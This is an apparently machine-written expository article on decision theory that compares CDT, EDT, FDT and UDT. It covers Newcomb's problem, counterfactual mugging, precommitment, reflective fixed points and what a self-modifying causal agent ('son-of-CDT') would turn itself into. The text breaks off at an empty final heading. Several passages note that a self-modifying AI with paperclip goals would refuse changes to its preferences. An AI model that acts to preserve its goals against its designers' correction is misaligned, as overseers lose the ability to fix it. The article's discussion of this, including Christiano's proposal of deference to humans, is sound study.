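# Multiple reflective fixed points: how self-modifying agents could settle on different decision theories

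## Newcomb-like problems and the main decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given its beliefs and preferences. A decision procedure is the rule that takes the agent from those beliefs, preferences and options to a choice. In most everyday situations, the leading proposals for this rule agree that the agent should weigh each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and take the option with the highest expected value. They can recommend different options when somebody else predicts the agent's choice or runs a copy of its reasoning. Humans rarely meet perfect predictors or exact copies of themselves, but software might, because other agents can duplicate or inspect its source code (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*). A program may also be able to rewrite its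 own decision procedure, which raises the questions of where such rewriting would stop and whether every capable agent would end up with the same procedure.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of earlier cases has already made her forecast and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to one-box. Dollars stand for units of whatever the agent values, so each extra dollar counts the same.

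One way to compare the options takes the predictor's record at face value. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) sets out the sums:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected payoff as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

The best-known argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already gone, so the agent's choice cannot change the probability p that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every state of the world that the agent cannot affect. The argument relies on the principle of causal dominance, which even some two-boxers criticise. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells,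 gives counterexamples to this principle and instead defends two-boxing with one that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

One-boxers point out that they end up richer than two-boxers. The usual reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person can do no better than take the extra $1,000, whatever the boxes already contain. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that this reply misdescribes the case. A predictor would be rewarding a way of thinking if she paid people for choosing the alphabetically first option because it came first. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she expects, and anyone can one-box. That seems right as a point about fairness, but it will not persuade a reader who thinks that once the boxes are full or empty, the only open question is whether to leave $1,000 behind.

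### What each theory holds fixed

Four decision theories matter for what follows, and under all of them an agent maximises expected value. They differ over which facts the agent should treat as changing, and which as fixed, when it imagines choosing differently. In the formulas, U is the value of the outcome, A is the agent's act, O is what the agent has observed, and E[ … | … ] is the expected value of the first item given the second.

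Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that has the highest expected value conditional on the agent's choosing it:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | A = a, O = o]

To evaluate an action a, an EDT agent holds its observations fixed and updates everything else as if it had learned that it did a. Learning that it one-boxed would make a full box 99% likely, so the agent expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, and it one-boxes.

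Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value:

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(A = a), O = o]

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. It sets the act from outside, as an experimenter would, and recomputes only what the act causally affects. Everything else stays the same, including the prediction and the contents of the box. The CDT agent therefore compares the acts using the same p for both, and two-boxes.

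Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may run in more than one place. A predictor who models an agent accurately is in effect computing the same function, much as two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum. An FDT agent chooses as if setting that output everywhere at once:

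FDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(F(o) = a)]

Here F(o) is the output of the agent's decision function given the observation o. The agent holds fixed whatever does not depend on that output. The prediction depends on it, so the FDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and takes one box.

FDT and EDT differ in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard analysis, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The lesion is not running a model of anyone's decision, so they hold it fixed when they imagine choosing differently. Some refined versions of EDT also smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that these versions two-box in Newcomb's problem. FDT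 and CDT differ when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player can cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A CDT agent defects because it cannot cause its twin to do anything. An FDT agent cooperates because the same computation determines both moves.

FDT's weak point is the graph its formula uses. Researchers have a developed account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, but no comparable account of how to determine what else would differ if a given function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

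Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It needs two further terms. A policy is a mapping from every possible observation to an act: a complete list of what to do in each situation that might arise. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before a given body of evidence. A UDT agent finds the policy that looks best from a fixed prior, and then does whatever that policy lists for the situation it is in:

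UDT: choose the policy π with the highest E[U | policy = π], using the prior; then do π(o)

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, shows that this is an unusual algorithm because the agent does all its evaluation before it looks at any input. When the input arrives, the agent only has to look up the answer.

Dai's first version left observations out of the calculation but still chose each act separately, which he soon found to be a flaw. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the flaw with a coin toss. The agent sees the result and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on the other result. An agent that decides each case separately may take the $10 if it expects that it would also do so on the other result. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once always gets $20. The repaired version, UDT 1.1, chooses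 this way and is the one the formula describes.

UDT and FDT are closely related. Both belong to the family called logical decision theory (LDT), whose members count logical as well as causal dependence on one's choice. The official difference is that Dai's UDT connects choice to outcome by conditioning on the choice, as EDT does, while FDT intervenes on a graph. In the formulation Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, an FDT agent also ranks policies rather than single acts.

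### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

The difference between acts and policies does not appear in Newcomb's problem, because the agent learns nothing before it chooses. It does appear in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city in exchange for $1,000, which the agent would have to withdraw on arrival. She cannot enforce the bargain once they arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether a promise to pay is sincere. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

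Once the agent has reached the city, paying, considered as an act, costs $1,000 and gains nothing, since the rescue is over. CDT and EDT agents therefore both refuse. The EDT agent refuses even though it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because it now conditions on having observed that it is safe, and given that observation, paying is no longer evidence about the rescue.

Paying does much better as a policy. If the driver reads payers and non-payers equally well, an agent with the policy of paying gets the lift 99% of the time and expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent with the policy of refusing gets the lift 1% of the time and expects to lose $990,000. FDT and UDT agents compare policies in this way even when they are already at the cash machine, so they pay. The theories split the same way in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent and the predictor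 fills the second only for agents who would one-box on seeing it full. EDT agents one-box when they cannot see the million but take both boxes when they can.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, unlike in the hitchhiker problem, the agent gets nothing in return for paying. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor, conventionally called Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows that the coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $100.

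Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450, against $0 for the policy of refusing. With these stakes, paying is the better policy as long as Omega's forecast on tails is right more than 55% of the time. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the original version, has the same structure but sets the prize at $10,000 and swaps the two sides of the coin, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950.

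After heads, the four agents compare these figures:

| Agent | Value it assigns to paying | Value it assigns to refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | −$100 | $0 | refuses |
| EDT | −$100 | $0 | refuses |
| FDT | $450 | $0 | pays |
| UDT | $450 | $0 | pays |

CDT and EDT agents have updated on heads, so they no longer consider the tails branch, which gave them their only reason to pay. The UDT agent still evaluates policies from the prior, in which heads and tails have equal weight. Dai models the case as a short program in which the agent's answer to "heads" appears twice, once when Omega asks for the money and once inside Omega's prediction, so choosing the answer determines both.

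FDT gives this verdict because its formula does not condition on the observation. An FDT agent that sees heads learns that it is setting its response to heads, and Omega's calculation on the tails side depends on that same response. MacDermott and colleagues identify this failure to condition as what makes a theory updateless, and they show that it, rather than the logical notion of causation, explains one-boxing with transparent boxes.

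CDT and EDT agents could end up paying in one case, where Omega predicts by running a simulation. An agent that sees heads may then wonder whether it is the simulated one, in which case handing over the $100 could bring the real agent its prize. The LessWrong analysis and the table both leave out this possibility.

### Precommitment

Agents who refuse to pay after heads would often have preferred, before the coin flip, to be agents who pay. A precommitment is a step taken now that makes a later act certain or penalizes failing to do it. Nesov describes a simple one, a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and does not get it. With the contract in force, even a CDT agent pays after heads, because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. The contract raises the agent's expected payoff from $0 to $450, so an agent that knows the game is coming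 should be willing to buy it for any fee below $450.

The timing of the offer affects CDT and EDT agents differently. Suppose Omega bases its prediction on a detailed scan of the agent. Before the scan, a CDT agent signs because it expects signing to affect the prediction. After the scan, signing can no longer do so, and the CDT agent refuses because it sees only an even chance of losing $100 for nothing, even though the coin hasn't landed. An EDT agent would sign at any time until it learns how the coin fell, because it still treats its decision as evidence about the prediction.

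Newcomb's problem shows the same sensitivity at higher stakes. Before the predictor makes her forecast, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,000, the difference between $990,000 and $11,000, for a device that forced it to one-box. After the forecast, it would refuse the device even for free. An EDT agent has no use for the device if the second box is opaque, but would want it if the boxes were transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that it would even pay for a blindfold, because seeing the million would lead it to take both boxes. These agents do not want every commitment, however. A CDT agent would refuse to commit to giving up smoking in the lesion problem, because the commitment would do nothing to prevent cancer.

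Buying commitments one at a time costs money and works only for an agent that anticipates the problem. Nesov's agent, for example, first hears of the game after the coin has landed. A more general option, for an agent with access to its own code, is to replace the decision procedure that keeps creating the need for commitments. The procedure that a CDT agent would choose to install is called son-of-CDT. A procedure is a reflective fixed point if no available replacement ranks higher by the procedure's own standard.

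## Reflective stability and the argument that reflection leads to one theory

An agent that can rewrite its decision procedure can use its present theory to choose among the procedures it could install, including the one it already runs. A CDT agent values the option "install X" at E[U | do(install X), O = o], and an EDT agent values it at E[U | install X, O = o]. FDT and UDT agents evaluate the option with their own formulas.

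### The successor map

Consider an agent that runs theory T at time t, with beliefs P and a menu M of procedures it could install. Let V(X) be the expected value it assigns to installing X when it calculates as T directs. The successor map takes T to the set of top-ranked options:

S(T) = every X in M for which no Y in M has V(Y) > V(X)

T is a reflective fixed point if T belongs to S(T). S(T) is a set because several procedures can tie for first place. The definition assumes that the agent gets only one offer to replace its procedure, so the procedure it installs makes all its later choices. Otherwise, a CDT agent that expected another offer tomorrow could rank keeping CDT as highly as replacing it, only because it could replace CDT then.

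The same theory can be a fixed point at one time and not at another. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows this with a CDT agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. At t = 1 the agent can modify itself, at t = 2 someone copies it, at t = 3 each copy can modify itself, and at t = 4 they play.

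At t = 1, whatever the agent installs will end up in both players. It expects 1 from keeping CDT, since both players would then defect, and 2 from a procedure that cooperates with its copy. CDT is therefore not in S(CDT). By t = 3, the other player already exists, and the agent cannot affect its move. If the other player will cooperate with probability p, the agent values a cooperating procedure at 2p and CDT at 2p + 1, so it keeps CDT. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, and it has learned nothing unexpected. Its choice changes because the other player's move depends causally on what the agent installs at t = 1 but not at t = 3.

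At t = 1, S(CDT) also has several members. One is FDT, because two FDT agents cooperate with each other. Another is a version of CDT modified only to cooperate in this game. So a problem can lead an agent to abandon its current theory without determining which theory replaces it.

Whether a decision theory is a reflective fixed point also depends on the agent's beliefs. A CDT agent that is sure it will never face a problem where CDT does badly has no reason to switch. FDT can fail to be a fixed point too. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to agents if and only if she predicts that they follow EDT. An FDT agent that expected to meet her, and had little else at stake, would switch to EDT first. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair. They informally define a fair problem as one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only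 on how the agent behaves in that problem.

They hold that FDT is reflectively stable on fair problems, "so far as we know". Their example is an FDT agent that has just received a blackmail letter. Paying now looks cheaper than refusing, so the agent might seem to gain by switching to CDT for long enough to pay. It does not want to switch, because it calculates that a procedure willing to do so would attract more blackmail. The claim remains informal because nobody has yet found a principled way to distinguish fair problems from unfair ones.

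### Accepting a copy and accepting only one's own kind

Belonging to S(T) is a weak condition, because S(T) may also contain very different procedures. For example, a satisficer accepts any option with an expected value above some bar, and does nothing if there is none. Suppose the bar is 10, and the satisficer expects 12 from installing a copy of itself and 40 from installing a maximiser, a procedure that always takes the option with the highest expected value. Both values are above the bar, so the satisficer finds the two options equally acceptable, and both procedures belong to its S(T).

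The satisficer is reflectively consistent, meaning that it accepts a copy of itself. Reflective stability is stronger because it requires every procedure in S(T) to share some stated property with T. The satisficer does not meet this condition for the property of satisficing, because it may install the maximiser even after copying itself a hundred times. The maximiser would not switch back, because it ranks 40 above 12.

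An agent's preferences can be stable even when its decision theory is not. A CDT agent that is about to meet its copy ranks CDT below the alternatives, so its decision theory fails even the weak condition. But its preferences meet the strong condition. If it wants paperclips, it installs a successor that also pursues paperclips, because a successor with other aims would make fewer of them.

### Self-recommending theories

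Philosophers raised the same issue before anyone applied it to software. In 1982 Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision method for a whole sequence of problems, which he called a "world", is itself a decision problem. He observed that a rule recommends itself in some worlds and a conflicting rule in others.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) makes this idea precise. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face, where each problem includes the agent's beliefs and preferences at the time. A perspective is a combination of beliefs and preferences from which these strategies can be evaluated. A rule is self-recommending from a perspective if the strategies describing how its followers behave are among those the rule ranks highest from that perspective.

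Three kinds of case would make almost any rule fail this test for reasons that have little to do with its quality, and Meacham excludes them:

- The agent expects its beliefs to change badly. It knows that a coin landed heads, for example, but will have forgotten by the time it can bet.
- The agent expects its preferences to change. It now values the happiness of others but will later care only about money, so it would rather bind its later self.
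- The agent expects to break the rule. An alcoholic would do best to go to the bar and not drink, but stays at home because she expects to give in.

Even with these cases removed, EDT is still not reflectively stable when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An EDT agent will take both boxes once it sees what they contain, but beforehand it prefers a rule of taking only one.

CDT can be unstable outside Newcomb-like problems too, though those have had most of the attention. Meacham uses a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which nobody predicts or copies anyone. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses 10. Taking any one piece cannot turn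 a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so a CDT agent gains by accepting it, whatever happens with the rest. It accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. An agent that takes only the first 100 pieces ends with just under 1.

Satan's apple also exposes a gap in the definition of S(T). Stopping after 101 pieces is slightly better than stopping after 100, and stopping after 102 is better still, so no stopping rule ranks highest and S(CDT) is empty. Meacham amends decision theory to permit, in such cases, any option within a tiny margin of the upper limit. S(CDT) then contains every rule that stops late enough.

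Both theories pass Meacham's test if the agent can bind itself, meaning that it has extra options that lead straight to the outcome of any complete plan it chooses. The EDT agent binds itself to one box before it looks, and Eve binds herself to stop. An agent with full control of its own code can do much the same by installing a procedure that carries out the plan. It abandons EDT or CDT at the first opportunity, but its rule still counts as self-recommending because the agent did what the rule recommended. Under the successor map, the rule does not count as self-recommending, because the agent no longer runs the procedure it started with. Meacham does not think that binding excuses either theory, since an agent with extra options faces a different problem from an agent without them.

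### Several fixed points, one, or none

The definition does not guarantee exactly one fixed point. For example, a menu might contain three invented procedures, A, B and C, each of which ranks exactly one option on the menu highest. The entries show which procedure an agent running each one would install.

| Procedure now running | First map | Second map | Third map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | B |
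| B | B | B | C |
| C | B | A | A |

The first map has two fixed points, A and B. An agent that starts with C switches to B and stays there. In the second map, B is the only fixed point, and every agent reaches it because agents with C switch to A, agents with A switch to B, and agents with B keep it. The third map has no fixed points, and an agent that kept receiving offers would cycle from A to B to C and back to A.

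Agents can disagree in this way even if they have the same preferences and beliefs. In the first map, an A agent might value the three procedures at 10, 8 and 3, while a B agent values them at 4, 9 and 6, because they disagree about what installing each one would change. The cycle, however, depends on agents treating each offer as their last. An A agent that looked further ahead would see that B would install C. It would then look for a version of B that could not modify itself, or reconsider whether to install B at all.

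A fixed point need not be a good procedure. When offered a menu of "alphabetical rule", "CDT", "EDT" and "FDT", an agent that follows the earlier rule of choosing the alphabetically first option will always install the alphabetical rule. The rule is a fixed point on this menu only because the agent applies the rule's own standard, which is a poor one. If the menu also included "abacus rule", the agent would install that instead.

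A fixed point also does not necessarily attract agents that start elsewhere. In an ordinary environment, CDT, EDT and FDT agents would all rank the alphabetical rule far below their own theories, so only an agent that began with it would end with it. The same is true of Procedure A in the first map. To show that reflection leads to a particular theory, one therefore has to show both that the theory is a fixed point and that agents with other theories would move towards it.

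### The convergence argument

The view that reflection leads every capable agent to the same decision theory rests on five premises:

1. Capable agents foresee situations in which their present procedure will do badly by its own standard.
2. They can replace that procedure.
3. The best replacement chooses policies rather than single acts.
4. The best procedure for choosing policies is FDT or UDT.
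5. Agents reach that procedure from every starting theory.

The last two are the disputed ones.

Timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, also treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation that other systems may run. In an early source, *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that an EDT or CDT agent able to modify itself will choose to imitate a timeless agent "on a large class of problems". This leaves open whether the agent would depart from the timeless theory on other problems.

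A blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein illustrates the first three premises. A researcher threatens a wealthy trading program with a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The program can stop the virus only by paying her $100 million within a day. She has obtained the program's source code, so she can predict its behaviour perfectly, and she will release the virus only if the program is going to pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. A procedure that refuses to pay never faces the virus and loses nothing. If the CDT agent sees the danger before the researcher gets its code, it expects to lose $100 million by keeping CDT and nothing by installing the refusing procedure, so it switches.

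Soares and Fallenstein also give a general reason for preferring policies. An agent that chooses whole policies can always choose the one an updating agent would follow, but an updating agent may fail to follow the best policy when it requires an act that now looks bad. Before it observes anything, an agent can therefore expect to do at least as well by choosing a policy as by updating. This reasoning assumes that the agent can list its possible observations in advance and that nobody penalises it for how it decides. The case for the first three premises is strong for an agent with good foresight and full control of its code.

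The fourth premise goes further than choosing policies, which settles when the agent evaluates its options but not what depends on the choice. Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless variant of CDT that ranks whole policies by their causal effects. An agent using this variant refuses the blackmailer in the case above. But in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself that already exists, it treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, whereas an FDT agent cooperates.

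Meacham's response to the binding cases also shows that "a procedure that chooses policies" describes a family of theories. Under Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", an agent follows the comprehensive strategy with the highest expected value given its initial beliefs and preferences. The theory has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how the agent calculates that value, and both choose complete plans.

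FDT and UDT are not fully specified either. Because FDT's graph problem remains open, two programmers could each build an FDT agent but disagree about which predictors' forecasts vary with the agent's choice. A UDT agent also needs a prior, and different priors can favour different policies. So establishing the fourth premise would not settle which version of FDT or UDT the agents reached.

The fifth premise has a more direct counterexample. Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. Suppose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy are the usual ones, and the agent can later install a procedure that either one-boxes or two-boxes. The expected values of installing each procedure are the same as those of one-boxing and two-boxing directly, so an EDT agent installs the one-boxing procedure and a CDT agent installs the two-boxing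 one. The two agents can have the same beliefs, preferences, options and moment of choice and still install different successors. If the CDT agent's successor also treats past forecasts as fixed, it has no reason to revise the decision later. CDT is exploitable for the same reason in the retro blackmail problem, in which the researcher already holds the agent's original code.

The main papers behind the convergence argument do not endorse the fifth premise. Soares and Fallenstein argue that programmers can't leave decision theory to the system itself, because self-modifying CDT agents would remove much of their bad behaviour but would not converge on a satisfactory procedure. They add that EDT is unstable for similar reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise describe a CDT agent that drops CDT for future problems but keeps using it in Newcomb-like problems already under way.

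In the FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and they count it against CDT that it advises agents to abandon it as soon as they can. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to bind its later self, and that the later self may rationally wish it had not been bound. Whether self-endorsement is a good test of correctness is disputed, but the test would not single out FDT in any case, because son-of-CDT seems to pass it too.

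The paper's argument from utility comes closer to supporting convergence. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that followers of CDT, EDT and FDT can all agree it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since FDT agents get more of what they want. They find it strange to agree with this and still hold that another theory is correct. But a causal decision theorist can agree and still choose differently for her daughter. Suppose the predictor has already filled the boxes. The mother would welcome the news that her daughter is a one-boxer, because it suggests that the box is full. But if she could decide which theory her daughter used, she would make her a two-boxer, to get the extra $1,000. CDT rejects the argument's step from what would be good news to what one should bring about.

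Yudkowsky objects that there are "multiple fixpoints in decision theory", and that CDT develops into son-of-CDT, not FDT. On this view, reflection still leads both CDT and EDT agents to give up their original procedures when they foresee certain problems, but it need not lead them to the same theory.

### What reflection leaves open

*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) names and defines the general phenomenon. Suppose a self-modifying AI could have any one of several properties and, whichever it has, will modify itself only into designs that keep that property, other things being equal. The choice among these properties is then a reflectively consistent degree of freedom. Despite the name, this definition uses the strong condition, since each kind of AI accepts only successors of its own kind.

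The standard example concerns preferences. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he sees that he would then kill people, and he judges that outcome by his current preferences. A machine that wants only paperclips refuses to become one that wants something else, for the same reason. In terms of the successor map, each set of preferences is a fixed point, and agents with other preferences don't usually move towards it. There are exceptions, such as when the reward for changing is large enough.

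Yudkowsky contrasts these cases with faults that an AI would correct as it became more capable. An AI that misunderstood general relativity, lost to humans at poker or crashed on seeing a picture of a dolphin would do worse by its own standard, so it would have a reason to fix the problem. An AI that wants paperclips when its designers wanted human flourishing has no such reason, because nothing has gone wrong by its own standard and becoming more intelligent only makes it better at producing paperclips.

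Decision theory appears to have the same feature. Yudkowsky observes that son-of-CDT and UDT both seem reflectively consistent, in different ways. There is some formal work on the updateless side, where Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches results on "tiling", the persistence of an agent's properties through self-modification. The case for son-of-CDT rests mostly on the informal reasoning above, which is a reason for some caution about the claim that there are two fixed points.

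The comparison with preferences is also limited, because an agent's initial preferences normally survive reflection whole, while CDT survives only in part. A CDT agent that foresees a prisoner's dilemma against its future copy can see that it will score a point less if it keeps using CDT, so it corrects the problem much as it would correct poor poker play. It does not change how it treats copies and forecasts that already exist, because by its own calculation it would gain nothing. Self-improvement therefore removes some of what an FDT agent would regard as mistakes, but not all of them.

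Yudkowsky extends the point to priors. An agent that reasons by updating a prior wants its copies to have the same prior, possibly updated on what it has learned. Some priors leave an agent open to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger gets money from the agent by promising an astronomically large reward that the agent considers very unlikely. Learning more about the world would not necessarily remove this weakness, because the agent uses the same prior to judge whether it is a weakness.

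Paul Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky, agrees that such settings do not correct themselves but questions whether designers need to find the right ones in advance. They could build a system that defers to human judgement, including the judgements people would reach after further reflection. It would use an interim decision theory and prior, then adopt whatever settings those people endorsed. He considers this approach more promising because designers seem to need the same techniques already to make a system defer to people about values. In terms of the successor map, the system would rank procedures by somebody else's standard, so its starting theory would have less influence on where it ended up. The deference would also have to be stable, because if the system used its interim theory to decide whether to keep deferring, that theory could still determine where it ended up.

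## What a causal reasoner would turn itself into

A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors or copies of itself can prepare in two ways. It can keep choosing by CDT and make a separate commitment for each problem it foresees, or it can replace CDT with a new general procedure. The same calculation supports both, but the agent still uses CDT only if it takes the first option.

### Buying commitments one at a time

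*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that obliges it to pay $2,000 if it two-boxes. After signing, taking the clear box would gain the agent $1,000 and cost it $2,000, so CDT recommends one-boxing. If the predictor makes her forecast after the signing and is right 99% of the time, the contract raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $690,000, which is the one-boxer's $990,000 less the fee. The agent therefore signs, but it still uses CDT afterwards, because the contract changes only the payoffs that its later self will compare.

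A commitment can also cover only part of a problem. MacDermott and colleagues consider an agent that can bind itself to one-box if it finds the second box full, which raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs and leaves the box empty, so the commitment doesn't apply and the agent takes the $1,000.

An agent that binds itself like this still disagrees with its later self about what to do. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which argues for logical decision theory, describes a CDT agent that pays $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the clear box behind. Once the predictor has gone, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away if somebody unexpectedly offered it the chance. It calculates that doing so gains it $900, even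 if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the second box empty. An agent that practices resolute choice carries out a plan because it was the best plan when the agent adopted it, so it would not need the assistant.

Replacing CDT removes the conflict, because the agent that faces the boxes no longer uses CDT. The agent also doesn't need to foresee each problem, because it only has to know what sort of dependence its later choices should take into account. If it had unlimited foresight and contracts were free, contracts would lead to the same behaviour as replacing CDT, since the agent could commit in advance for every situation it might meet.

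### Why the first chance differs from the second

In Soares and Fallenstein's copying case, an agent can modify itself at t = 1, before somebody copies it, and again at t = 3, after the copying but before the copies play a prisoner's dilemma at t = 4. At t = 1, a CDT agent modifies itself to cooperate, which raises its score from 1 to 2. A CDT agent that is still unmodified at t = 3 refuses to make the same change.

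At t = 1 the agent also has to plan for its second chance to modify itself, at t = 3. Suppose it adds a single patch, "cooperate in the game at t = 4", and uses CDT for every other choice, including whether to keep the patch. At t = 3 each copy would treat the other's move as fixed and calculate that dropping the patch gains it a point. Both would drop it and end with 1 point each. The agent can foresee this at t = 1, so it needs a successor that also turns down the second offer. To get one, it has to change how it will choose later modifications as well as its move in the game.

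An agent that missed the first chance to modify itself and still runs CDT at t = 3 keeps CDT, because defecting then looks one point better whatever the other player does. This holds even if the agent knows that both players will decide alike. That knowledge can change its estimate of how likely the other player is to cooperate, but it uses the same estimate for both options, so defecting still looks one point better.

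Cooperation is the best policy to install at t = 1 only because the copies are interchangeable. If each player could tell whether it was the original, and the agent at t = 1 cared only about the original's score, the agent would do better to install a procedure that defects in the original and cooperates in the copy. The original would then get 3, the lone defector's score. A CDT agent installs whatever policy it calculates at the time will have the best effects, and in many problems that policy happens to look cooperative.

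### The successor's fixed point of view

Soares and Fallenstein explain the reversal in terms of an agent's optimisation target, meaning its preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. In the copying case the preferences stay the same, but the method starts from the present each time, and by t = 3 more of the world is fixed. A CDT agent's optimisation target therefore drifts. At any moment the agent would like to stop the drift, because its later self will aim at something slightly different from what it aims at now.

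Their general result follows from this. At time t, a CDT agent prefers to install a procedure that will always do what would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals of time t. In the notation used for the other theories:

Son-of-CDT, installed at t: choose the policy π with the highest E[U | do(policy from t onwards = π), O = oₜ]; then do π(o)

Here oₜ is everything the agent had observed by time t, when it modified itself, and o is whatever its successor observes later. The formula has the same two-step structure as UDT's, but it uses the agent's beliefs at t as the prior and counts only what the choice of policy at t would cause.

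In counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent modifies itself before it learns how the coin fell and before Omega scans it. It calculates that a policy of paying is worth $450, so it installs a successor that pays $100 on heads, even though the successor will know by then that it cannot win. If the agent had already seen heads before it could modify itself, it would value the same policy at −$100 and install a successor that refuses to pay.

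### Seven o'clock

In Arbital's version of the result, a computer program starts with CDT and gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am. It would rewrite itself to one-box against any predictor who learns about its code after 7am and to two-box against any predictor who learned about it earlier. In Arbital's words, logical decision theorists describe this successor as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am".

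The program's calculation differs between the two cases because, when it rewrites itself at 7am, it can still affect a scan at 8am but not one made at 6am. The predictor's knowledge doesn't explain the difference. A predictor who scanned the program at 6am can work out that it will rewrite itself at 7am, and she can predict its 9am choice as well as one who scanned it at 8am.

The program keeps the exception instead of simply installing FDT, even though agents that one-box against everybody end up richer. Agents like it usually find the second box empty after an early scan, but the program treats this as information about its luck and still calculates that the exception is worth an extra $1,000.

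The same line separates copies: the successor defects against a clone made at 6am and cooperates with one made at 8am.

The cutoff is 7am only because the program modified itself then. An otherwise identical program that modified itself at noon would have a cutoff of noon. The table shows what each program chooses in a Newcomb's problem played at 2pm, depending on when the predictor scanned the program.

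| Procedure running at 2pm | Scan at 6am | Scan at 9am | Scan at 1pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, never modified | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes |
| Son-of-CDT, installed at noon | two boxes | two boxes | one box |
| Son-of-CDT, installed at 7am | two boxes | one box | one box |
| FDT | one box | one box | one box |

"Son-of-CDT" is therefore a family of programs, with one member for each moment at which a CDT agent might rewrite itself. The members do not merge later. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents the successor creates keep the moment at which the CDT agent first wrote the code. The table suggests why. The 7am program would not move its line to noon, because being willing to do so would have lost it the million with a predictor who scanned it at 9am. The noon program would not move its line back to 7am, because it regards the 9am scan as settled and sees only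 a loss of $1,000. Each prefers itself to the other, so both are reflective fixed points.

Delay loses money for the same reason. If an agent waits from 7am to noon to modify itself, it expects $11,000 instead of $990,000 in every later game with a predictor who scanned it between those times. A CDT agent that foresees such games has good reason to modify itself at the first opportunity.

The successor acts as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its creation. Some correlations are therefore excluded no matter when a successor is created. If two programs reasoned in the same way but were so far apart that no signal could ever pass between them, their similarity would not give them or any of their successors a reason to cooperate with each other.

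### Retro blackmail

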